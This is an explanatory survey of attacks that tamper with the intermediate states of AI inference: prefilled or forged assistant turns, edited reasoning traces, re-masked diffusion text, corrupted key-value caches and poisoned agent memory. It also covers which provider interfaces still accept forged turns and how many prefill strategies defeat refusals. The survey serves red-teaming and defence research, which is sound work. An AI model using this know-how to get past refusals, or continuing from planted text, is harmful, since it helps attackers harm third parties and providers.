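# Attacks that tamper with the intermediate states of AI inference

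## What is an intermediate state, and what counts as tampering with it?

Most generative AI systems build their output in steps. A chatbot writes its answer a fragment at a time, an image generator cleans up a noisy picture over many rounds, and an AI agent works through a task by acting, recording the result and choosing its next action. The intermediate state is whatever the system carries from one step to the next. An attacker who tampers with this state changes it partway through the process, and the system continues from the changed version. The attacker doesn't alter the user's request or the trained model. Researchers have studied these attacks under several names (prefill attacks, output-prefix attacks, reasoning injection), mostly depending on which kind of state they studied.

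### The loop

Write $x$ for the request, $s_t$ for the state after $t$ steps, and $f$ for one step of the procedure: the model, any random choice it involves, and the software around it. The procedure repeats

$$s_{t+1} = f(x, s_t)$$

until it reaches a stopping point, and the final state contains the answer. The important thing about $f$ is how little it takes in. It receives the request and the current state, and no separate record of how that state came about. If someone swaps $s_t$ for another state $\hat{s}_t$ in the right format, the next step computes $f(x, \hat{s}_t)$, and every later step builds on the swap.

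State tampering means replacing or editing an intermediate state so that later steps continue from something the procedure did not produce. The definition does not depend on motive, because the mechanism is the same whether or not the person making the change is an attacker. For example, developers sometimes write the opening of a model's reply themselves to set its format, and researchers alter a model's reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it.

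### A sum with one altered line

A school arithmetic problem shows the whole thing in miniature. Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times that many, and another friend then takes half of what he has. The working runs to three lines:

1. 14 × 3 = 42
2. 42 + 14 = 56
3. 56 ÷ 2 = 28

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, changed the second line to 42 + 14 = 54 and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to finish. The model halved 54 and answered 27, without remarking on the error. Its last step was correct, so the wrong answer came entirely from the state that step started from.

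The question and the first line are still intact, though, so the model has what it needs to correct the error. If it recomputes 42 + 14, it gets 56 and a final answer of 28. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this on a similar problem, where the researchers had changed 40 − 7 = 33 to 40 − 7 = 89. It called 89 a typo, restored 33 and finished correctly. Across 13 models and 100 problems, one false equation lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%. Small models accounted for most of the drop. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall.

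This experiment fits the definition only loosely, because the model apparently took the bad line for somebody else's work. Gemini's note referred to it as part of "the partial solution". Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, came closer to true state tampering. They took reasoning that a model had written on the way to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They sorted the results into error propagation (answering 27 in the button problem), self-correction, where the model points out the bad line and fixes it, and silent bypass, where it reaches 28 as though the bad line were not there. When the edit changed numbers, Google's small Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school problems and in 64.5% on harder multistep arithmetic. An edit to the state does damage only to the extent that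 later steps depend on the changed part, and on easy problems they may hardly depend on it.

### What the state consists of

For an ordinary language model, the state is the text it has written so far. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the request and the tokens already written, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one and appends it. In the notation of Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, model $M$ draws its next token $y_t$ from $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. If someone else supplies the first $k$ tokens, the model's own writing starts at

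$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

Text placed at the start of the assistant's turn in this way is a prefill. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the stage in which a model reads in its prompt before it writes anything, as *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) does. That sense is unrelated.)

Tampering can also happen partway through a reply. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested this on 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Whenever a model produced the word "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the model continued. The questions themselves stayed the same. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of the affected replies became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the inserted word.

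The model receives a conversation as one long sequence, so a small formatting program, the chat template, has to mark who wrote what. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the template usually wraps each message in special tokens that give its role (system, user or assistant), then adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, which cues the model to reply. Special tokens are reserved vocabulary entries that carry "structural meaning rather than linguistic content" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). These markers are the only formal sign that a passage is the model's own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a passage identical to the byte, changed only the role marker around it, and found that the marker influenced whether models flagged an error.

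The model also does not remember the conversation between calls. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, call the appearance of a continuous conversation an "illusion", which the software maintains by resubmitting all the earlier messages each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with each request, and adds that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. OpenAI likewise describes each text request as "independent and stateless", although both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* says that assistant messages are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions", and a forged assistant turn exploits that presumption.

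Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, add a reasoning trace to the state. The trace sits in the same sequence as everything else, usually between special markers, and the model conditions its answer on it. Whether a user can see or edit the trace depends on the harness, the software that assembles the model's context, calls the model and runs its tools. Brůna and colleagues point out that the model's weights do not determine this.

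A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in some of them each round, instead of writing from left to right. Its intermediate state is a partly masked text. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes a little each round, so its intermediate state is a partly noised image. Someone with access between rounds could write a word into a masked position or alter the image.

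An agent's intermediate state is its scratchpad, which holds the plan, notes, tool results and past actions that the agent keeps and rereads. Each step of the agent's loop is a whole model call followed by an action, and each call runs its own token-by-token loop. The scratchpad can last much longer than a half-written sentence and may stay in a file or database for days, where people and other programs can reach it.

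### Neighbouring attacks

Three better-known attacks can produce the same bad output by changing some other part of the loop.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Which runs it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt | The request $x$ | Before the loop starts | Those that use the prompt |
| Backdoor | The weights, by way of the training process | Before release | Those whose input contains a trigger |
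| Edited weights | The weights, directly | After training | All runs of the edited copy |
| State tampering | The state $s_t$ | Between two steps | The current run, and later ones if the system saves the state |

The literature does not make these distinctions consistently. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a proposal for verifying that a remote computer ran a model faithfully, separates changes to the weights from changes to the text, but it classes rewriting the assistant's output and changing the user's prompt together as "prompt tampering". Under the definition above, a rewritten output becomes a tampered state as soon as a later step reads it.

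Input attacks and state tampering are harder to tell apart in agents, because outside material enters the scratchpad all the time. If an agent opens a web page that contains hostile instructions and the harness records the page faithfully, the attack came in as input, because the scratchpad holds exactly what the procedure produced. If someone edits the stored copy of the page afterwards, that is state tampering, even if the resulting text is the same as in the first case.

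A harder case is text that arrives as ordinary input but passes for the model's own words. A user might write a message that looks like an assistant turn, or a document might contain a passage in the style of a reasoning trace. Only $x$ has changed, but the model receives $x$ and $s_t$ as one sequence and has to infer where one stops and the other begins. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) observes that this ought to be easy, because the special tokens are the only valid markers and a two-layer network could learn to follow them. Yet all the frontier models in the study were highly susceptible. The paper's explanation is that models can pick up other cues to who is speaking, which work well on training data but fail on text designed to mislead. Such spoofing has a similar effect to state tampering but needs a different defense, since checking that the stored state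 is genuine would not detect it.

### Refusals and attack success rate

Much of the research studies tampering as a way to get past a model's refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, typically with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, or with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models to follow a written set of principles. Struppek and colleagues note that this training often makes refusal words very probable immediately after a harmful request. An attacker who supplies the opening of the reply skips the step at which the model was most likely to refuse.

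Studies usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as reaching the attacker's goal. The judge is generally another model or a simple filter, and the choice of judge can change the rate a good deal. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic judges the same responses from two Llama models under one attack and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable and another Llama-3, while the human labels showed little difference between the two models.

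The test requests can also be flawed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found supposedly harmful prompts in a published test set that asked for nothing more harmful than tips on using adult dating apps. Their more serious criticism is that success rates depend on the number of tries. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. This is about 98% at $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, the number of responses per request in one study they examined. A high success rate may therefore reflect many tries more than a vulnerable model. When Struppek and colleagues sent each harmful request to an updated version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 115 times with no prefill, 83% of the requests drew a harmful answer at least once. A prefill success rate for that model is therefore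 hard to interpret without knowing how many tries were allowed.

State tampering also creates a scoring problem, because the attacker wrote part of the final text. A judge that reads the whole reply may mistake the planted words for compliance by the model. Brůna and colleagues remove the planted opening before scoring, and Struppek and colleagues don't show the prefill to either of their judges.

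## Who can write to a model's intermediate state?

To tamper with a model's intermediate state, an attacker must be able to write to it between two steps. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can change any part of the state, while a customer of a hosted model can change only what the provider's interface accepts. Other attackers have no account with the provider and work through a web page, a saved file, a relay or the server's memory.

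| Attacker | Access needed | What they can write | Likely goal | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person running open weights | The weights and a computer that can run them | Any part of the state, at any step | Output the model would refuse to give | People the output is used against |
| API customer | An account, and an interface that accepts the text | Assistant turns, sometimes reasoning | Refused output, or the model's hidden reasoning | People the output is used against, or the provider |
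| Outsider | A page, email or document that an agent will read | Input only, which may imitate the state | Turning the agent against its user | The agent's user |
| Editor of stored state | Write permission on a memory file, database or log | Saved notes, plans and messages | Steering later sessions | Whoever uses the agent next |
| Intermediary | A place on the route between customer and model | Every message it forwards, in both directions | Steering the customer's sessions | The customer and its users |
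| Person controlling the serving machine | Administrator rights, or a way to cause hardware faults | Text, cached values, anything else in memory | Sabotaging, steering or reading other people's sessions | The service's customers |

### Attackers who are also the user

An attacker who runs an open-weights model, or whose software sends requests to a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), tampers with their own session. They deceive nobody in the conversation, and the harm usually falls on people outside it, such as the recipients of a phishing email that the model should have refused to write. Passwords and encrypted connections don't prevent this, because the attacker is the legitimate account holder or owns the machine.

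Attackers have the widest access when a model's weights are open. They can write the opening of a reply, edit the reasoning trace or pause a diffusion language model between rounds. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) attacks three diffusion language models between rounds by erasing words already chosen and writing others in their place. The attack doesn't change the prompt or the weights. It only requires a point between rounds where the attacker's code can run, which common software for running open models provides.

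An organisation that hosts an open-weight model can also unintentionally give its users some of this access. Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, reported in 2026 that Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three programs for serving models, do not by default check whose message comes last in a request. If a shop runs its customer-service bot on such a server, any visitor who can send it raw requests can write the beginning of the bot's reply.

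A customer attacking a hosted model needs an account and knowledge of the provider's message format, and Brůna and colleagues point out that any ordinary user has both. The customer may want to get past a refusal or to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could edit the earlier conversation to make Claude print reasoning that the API otherwise returns only in encrypted form. Competitors want such reasoning to train their own models, so in this case the victim is the provider.

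### Which interfaces accept a forged turn?

The answer depends on the provider, the model and sometimes the particular web address. In September 2026 Brůna and colleagues published this comparison of what an ordinary customer could do:

| Interface | Continues from a supplied assistant turn? | Has an editable reasoning field? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, Google's native interface | No | No |
| Gemini 3, OpenAI-compatible interface | Yes | No |
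| DeepSeek V4, beta interface | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions and Responses | No (ignores it) | No |

Google runs the second Gemini interface so that software written for OpenAI's models can use Gemini with few changes. The native interface had stopped accepting prefills, but this compatibility interface still accepted them, so the researchers used it to attack Gemini. Gemini and Claude had no reasoning field they could write to, so they put an imitation reasoning block, with its markers, inside the supplied assistant text. They did not attack any OpenAI model, so the last row describes only the interface.

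OpenAI accepts assistant messages as conversation history, so "ignores" presumably means that its models start a fresh reply instead of continuing the last message. This matters for reading other tests, because an interface can accept a request without an error and still not continue from the supplied words. Do lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as accepting prefills through Microsoft's Azure service. But in the GPT-4o example that Do prints, the supplied text opens a JSON object (a common data format) and the model's reply opens a new one instead of completing the first, which looks as if the model is answering after a finished message.

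Several providers have been withdrawing prefill. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended it to developers as a "powerful technique". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, did not support it. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic accepts prefills only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models that it has not yet retired, and returns an error on all others. Haiku 4.5, the model in the comparison, therefore accepts prefills, but its successor, Haiku 5.5, does not. Partner platforms that host Claude set their own retirement dates, so an old model may still accept prefills there after Anthropic has retired it.

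Google had documented a similar rule by 28 July 2026. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and every later model, a request that ends with a model turn returns an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* applies this rule to both of Google's native request formats. The July notice does not mention the compatibility interface, though, and Google's undated guide *OpenAI compatibility* now uses the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. Only testing would show whether that interface also rejects these requests.

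As of 18 November 2026, DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* still lets a customer force an answer to begin with supplied text, which is known as prefill. The customer can also supply the reasoning for that turn if the request includes an opening for the answer. Both features are in beta. In a forum post quoted by Do, an OpenAI engineer said the company had never planned to offer prefill. The engineer called it very useful for developers but said that "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

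The company hosting a model may set a different rule from the company that made it. Amazon's Bedrock service rejected every request in Do's tests that ended with an assistant turn, so the attack never reached DeepSeek-R1 or Llama-3.1-8B. The 0% success rate Do records for both therefore doesn't measure how the models would have responded. Huawei Cloud, however, advertises support for requests that end with an assistant turn, for use in code completion and automated writing. Its documentation, updated on 6 August 2026, includes a sample request with a DeepSeek model.

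All these bans apply to the last turn only, and Anthropic still lets customers write the earlier assistant messages. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), when a conversation with a newer Claude model ends in an assistant message, the Agno agent framework adds a user message after it so that the request goes through. The assistant message stays in the history as an earlier turn, whoever wrote it. It is unclear from Do's results how much the bans weaken an attack, because the most successful attempts combined a forged earlier turn with a prefill and did not use the earlier turn alone.

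### Payload and delivery

The Gemini case illustrates the distinction between payload and delivery, which Brůna and colleagues take from the study of malware. The payload is the text the attacker wants the model to continue from, and the delivery is whatever puts it there. Google removed one means of delivery when it closed the native interface to prefills, but the same payload still worked through another.

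Brůna and colleagues list three further ways to deliver an opening:

- a system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) that dictates how replies must begin
- a series of examples that sets a pattern for the model to follow
- logit biasing, a setting that raises or lowers the probability of chosen tokens

None of these is state tampering as defined here, because the model produces the opening words itself. A check on who wrote the reply would not detect them. The next token still depends on the same words in the same place, so a model that cannot recover from a bad opening is vulnerable in all four cases. The researchers therefore call closing one API hole "necessary but not sufficient".

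They also argue that the underlying weakness, a model's trust in its own previous output, cannot be removed without retraining, so the harness has to keep attackers' text out. Their own results suggest that training deserves more weight than they give it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the deliveries but almost never complied with the payload.

### Attackers who are not the user

An outsider usually has the least access. They can publish a web page or send an email for somebody's agent to read, perhaps hoping the agent will forward private files. Such text is only input, but it can imitate other parts of the state. Brůna and colleagues cite ChatInject, an attack that mimics the chat template to plant forged assistant replies in user input.

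The harness loads an altered file as the agent's own record, so someone who can edit stored state does not need to imitate anything. The editor might be a colleague with access to a shared folder, an intruder in a database or another program running on the same computer. The user may see nothing unusual, since the change happens between sessions. A false note may also outlive the file it was written in. In May 2026 Anthropic began a trial of a feature called dreams, which reads an agent's memory store and past transcripts and writes a reorganised store with the duplicates merged. The note could reappear in the new store in different words, which would make it harder to trace.

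Intermediaries also have a great deal of access. Many customers reach models through a gateway, a program that offers one interface to several providers and passes requests along. Encryption protects messages on the way to and from the gateway, but the gateway itself handles the plain text. Each request usually carries the whole conversation, so a dishonest gateway could rewrite any earlier turn. It could also alter a reply, which the customer's software would then save and send as history with the next request. An agent that writes code would be an attractive target, since altering its plan could change the program it writes.

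Even honest intermediaries affect what reaches the model. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes how the gateway forwards supplied openings for assistant messages to DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic, and Agno's extra user message is a small, well-meant change to the conversation. Do warns that each such connection can reopen a route that the provider has closed. Storing the conversation on the provider's side would leave less room for tampering. Anthropic introduced this as a beta feature on 2 November 2026. Each later request sends only the new messages, so a gateway would no longer handle the old turns, although it could still change new ones.

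### Read access is not write access

Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion language model launched in February 2026, can stream partly finished text to the customer during denoising, which lets the customer see the intermediate state but not change it. Singh cites this option as evidence that access to intermediate states "is a design feature" of production systems and not just of research prototypes. But Singh's attacker must both observe and modify the state. To carry out the attack, a Mercury 2 customer would also need a way to send an altered sequence back and have the server resume from it.

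Read access is still useful to an attacker, who can try different prompts and compare the rounds at which a refusal appears, though this is an attack on the input.

Customers can also have write access without read access. A customer using one of the newer Claude models can freely write earlier assistant messages, but receives the model's reasoning only as an encrypted block, which the customer must send back unchanged. One kind of access can sometimes lead to the other, as when edited conversations made Claude print its reasoning.

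### Tampering with cached attention values

Someone who controls the serving machine can change the state without touching any text. Most language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ at every layer. To process token $t$, an attention unit compares a query vector $q_t$ with all the keys so far and uses the results to weight the values:

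$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the reply grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each step. The model in effect works from this second, numerical copy of the conversation. Changing $k_i$ alters how much attention token $i$ receives, and changing $v_i$ alters what the token contributes. Neither change affects the written conversation, so a check of the text alone would miss both.

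*Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) replaced a stretch of the cache, partway through a reply, with values computed from text on another topic, and the model carried on from the replacement. Overwriting later layers redirected the output consistently, while changes to early layers or to only part of the layers had less effect. In *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025), the cruder method of disturbing the cached keys of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Gemma models also caused failures in tasks that included question answering and summarisation.

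Those experiments assume that the attacker can write to the cache at will. *CacheTrap* (2025) assumes only that the attacker can flip one bit in the cache, once, while the model is running. The attacker uses a public dataset to work out beforehand which cached values matter most. According to *HijackKV* (2026), the flip forces a misclassification of the attacker's choosing without changing the weights or the input. Checking the model file afterwards would therefore not reveal the attack.

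These fault attacks are a particular concern where several customers share a server. Serving software divides the cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. *BlockJack* (November 2026) uses a hardware fault to change a table entry for the attacker's own request. The model then reads the victim's cached conversation while answering the attacker, and the victim's session is unaffected.

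Some systems also reuse cached values for later requests, which gives attackers another way to tamper with them. The keys and values of a token depend on the text before it (except in the first layer), so a harmless sentence can have different cached values if it follows a malicious one. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack that uses this by planting poisoned reasoning to influence the cached values of a later, innocent-looking trace. The attacker needs only the system's ordinary chat window, without a hardware fault or access to the server.

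## Why does a forged assistant turn get a model to continue?

Because a language model builds its reply one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply $y_{1:T}$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors at any position $k$:

$$P_M(y_{1:T} \mid x) = P_M(y_{1:k} \mid x)\; P_M(y_{k+1:T} \mid x, y_{1:k})$$

The first factor is the chance that the model opens its reply this way, and the second is the chance that it continues this way given that opening. When an attacker supplies the opening $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, the first factor drops out, leaving only $P_M(y_{k+1:T} \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$. If a model's refusals depend mainly on how it opens a reply, a prefill removes most of its protection.

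An example with invented probabilities shows how large the effect can be. Two models receive the same harmful request. Each starts its reply with a refusing word such as "Sorry" 99% of the time, and those replies always end as refusals. The other 1% of replies start with an agreeing word, and the models differ only in how they continue those replies.

| Invented probabilities | Model A | Model B |
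|---|---|---|
| First word refuses | 99% | 99% |
| Model turns back and refuses after an agreeing first word | 5% | 90% |
| Harmful reply to an ordinary request | 0.95% | 0.1% |
| Harmful reply when the attacker supplies the agreeing word | 95% | 10% |

A tester who sends each harmful request once would see both models refuse more than 99% of the time. With the first word fixed, model A almost always complies, because its 99% chance of refusing depended on generating that word itself.

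### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that chat models of the time were like model A. They call the problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's predictions mostly over the first few tokens of a reply.

Some of their evidence comes from base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could make them look safe just by teaching them to start one. The safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B opened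 96.1% of its replies to the same instructions with one of two stock phrases.

The researchers also compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers written in advance. They measured the gap at each position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

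The trained model's predictions differed from those of a model that had never learned to refuse much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. A few words in, the two models predicted much the same text. As the researchers prefilled more tokens of such answers, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example replies rarely start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because it scores replies that the model wrote itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for training to correct.

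Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training adjusts the weights most where the model's predictions have the most room to improve, and a base model already predicts the later words of a refusal fairly well. They show that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the weights is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, training on the later tokens barely changes the weights.

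Real models are far from that limit. Lyu and colleagues consider probabilities around 0.5 high for ordinary prose, and at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which rules out very little. The theorem is best read as an idealised account of a tendency they measured in two Llama base models, where the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both refusals and harmful answers.

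Shallow alignment results from the training method, so a different method can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this rather than a new survey.

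### Does the model still register the harm?

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows why a prefill can't directly hide from the model that a request is harmful. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, and the prefill comes after the request, so the model's internal representation of the request is the same with or without the prefill.

Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With a prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 97 of 100 harmful requests. The probe gave the requests it complied with an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, against 0.055 for harmless requests. (The signals do change during the reply, where Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, found that the refusal signal fades to the level of a harmless request while the harm signal stays detectable.)

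To find out why the model still complies, Kwon blocked the first part of the model's own output from attending to the prefill. Harmful continuations became much rarer. In a base model with no safety training, the same change cut harmful content from 64% of replies to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Because the base model had no trained refusal to overcome, Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began. Most of these experiments used models with under 4 billion parameters, although the drop in refusals also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model. Kwon detected refusals by searching for stock phrases.

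If ordinary continuation is the cause, the start of the reply shouldn't be the only vulnerable place. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. The reply could turn harmful even after a long refusal. Training a model to refuse for longer at the start would not fix this, because the model must also be able to abandon a harmful passage wherever it occurs.

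### The first priming attacks

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the best-known automated attack on chat models in 2023, searches for a string of characters to add to the user's request that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, pointed out that anyone running an open-weight model can skip the search and write the agreement into the reply. Their helper model took about a second to write each opening, compared with the one or two hours they cite for search-based methods.

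Researchers tested two kinds of forged opening on 485 harmful requests. One only agreed to help, and the other also began the answer. By the researchers' own labels, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 0.4% of the requests with no attack, 35.3% after an opening that only agreed, and 90.9% after one that also began the answer. On Vicuna, a model with weaker defences, an automatic judge found that both kinds succeeded about 85% of the time.

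For Llama-2-7B, the labels from Llama Guard, the automatic judge, differed considerably from the human labels. Llama Guard put the stronger attack's success rate at 66.2%, apparently because it gave too much weight to apologies and missed the harmful content around them. A single author assigned the human labels and counted a reply as harmful even if the model later backed out. Vega and colleagues also note that some "successful" replies were vague or possibly wrong, and that getting a good harmful answer seemed much harder than getting any harmful answer.

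### The FAR.AI study

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published what was then the largest study of prefill attacks. It covered 50 open-weight models from six developers, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Its main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

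The researchers defined 23 strategies for writing an opening. Some simply agreed to help, some claimed authority or permission, and some disguised the text with odd spelling or symbols. A publicly available model with its refusals removed wrote the openings for 20 of the strategies, and short programs created those for the other three by altering existing openings. Each strategy had five variants per request, for a total of 115 openings per request and 20,585 across all requests.

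Two automatic judges scored the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much a reply would help someone do harm, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard gave a yes-or-no verdict. In the main results, an attack counts as a success only if both judges rated it as one.

To account for repeated tries, the researchers also sent each model every request 115 times with no prefill. In this baseline, model A in the toy example would give at least one harmful reply about 67% of the time.

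#### Best strategy and any strategy

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. Let $S(r,a)$ equal 1 if at least one of the five variants of strategy $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests, the two rates are

$$R_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} S(r,a), \qquad R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \max_{a} S(r,a).$$

The best-strategy rate is the attacker's success rate when the single most successful strategy is used for every request. The any-strategy rate can never be lower, because it is the success rate when the attacker can use a different strategy for each request. Suppose one strategy works on requests 1 to 6 out of ten and another works on requests 5 to 10. The best-strategy rate is 60%, but the any-strategy rate is 100% because at least one strategy works on each request.

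For five of the six large recent models that the researchers compared most closely, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests, and at least one strategy succeeded on close to 100%. (The GPT-OSS figure comes from prefills that left the model's reasoning stage empty.) The two rates were furthest apart for Qwen3-Next Thinking, at about 32% and 75%. Different strategies evidently worked on different requests, so blocking only the most successful one would have left much of the risk.

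#### Why didn't larger models do better?

Parameter count made little difference to the any-strategy rate, most clearly in the Qwen3 results, which also show a limit of the measure. The Qwen3 models reason before they answer, so the prefills went at the start of the reasoning.

| Qwen3 model | Any strategy: no prefill | Any strategy: prefill | Best strategy: no prefill | Best strategy: prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
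| 0.6B | 74.9% | 91.6% | 55.3% | 81.6% |
| 1.7B | 60.3% | 93.3% | 40.8% | 80.4% |
| 4B | 31.8% | 92.2% | 14.0% | 74.3% |
| 8B | 41.9% | 95.0% | 17.9% | 68.7% |
| 14B | 40.2% | 96.1% | 16.2% | 55.3% |
| 32B | 65.9% | 97.8% | 27.9% | 81.6% |

Without a prefill, the 4-billion-parameter model was far safer than the smallest one, but an attacker who could choose from 115 prefills succeeded on more than 90% of requests at every model size. Struppek and colleagues suggest that vulnerability depends more on training data and alignment than on parameter count. Their suggestion fits the mechanism, because a larger model is no more likely to have been trained on replies that start to help and then stop.

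The any-strategy rate, though, is too close to its ceiling to show much improvement. The best-strategy rate, which is further from its ceiling, fell from 81.6% to 55.3% between the smallest model and the 14-billion-parameter one, then returned to 81.6% at 32 billion. Vega and colleagues also found the larger of two Llama-2 models somewhat harder to attack, with a success rate of 51% against 66% for the smaller one. Size may therefore help a little against an attacker with few tries, but not reliably, and in one newer Qwen family the larger models were more vulnerable.

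#### Why do openings about the topic work better?

Across the six large models, a generic agreement to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, while an agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful strategies were an imitation of a system message, an invented scholarly citation, and an opening that announced the answer. They averaged between 67% and 74%, and all three mentioned the topic. Strategies that garbled the text did poorly.

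The study doesn't test why, but the formula suggests an explanation. Many continuations still read naturally after a generic agreement, including a harmless version of the answer or a warning, but fewer do after an opening that has already introduced the harmful subject. Generic agreements are also the most familiar kind of prefill, so developers may have trained models to resist them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the topic, because the more specific openings also tend to be longer, and Qi and colleagues found that success rises with the number of prefilled tokens.

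#### How much do these rates overstate the danger?

The any-strategy rate describes a persistent attacker, who can easily make 115 tries on a model they run themselves. But the attacker also has to recognise which of the 115 replies are good, and someone who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. The study did not check whether the harmful replies were correct, but the researchers expect that most were, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

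A manual check found that the judges made a few errors in both directions, but these did not seem to affect the overall pattern. Requiring two judges to agree guards against false alarms but makes it easier to miss real harm. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best-strategy rate was 91.1% according to one judge and 98.3% according to the other, but 55.3% when both had to agree on the same reply.

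Most of the requests asked for general information, which a model can largely recall from training. Some prefills might do worse on specialised technical problems that take long reasoning, which the study did not include. Prefills that skipped GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all strategies. The Qwen3-Next models, which kept their reasoning stage, lost little or no accuracy with most strategies.

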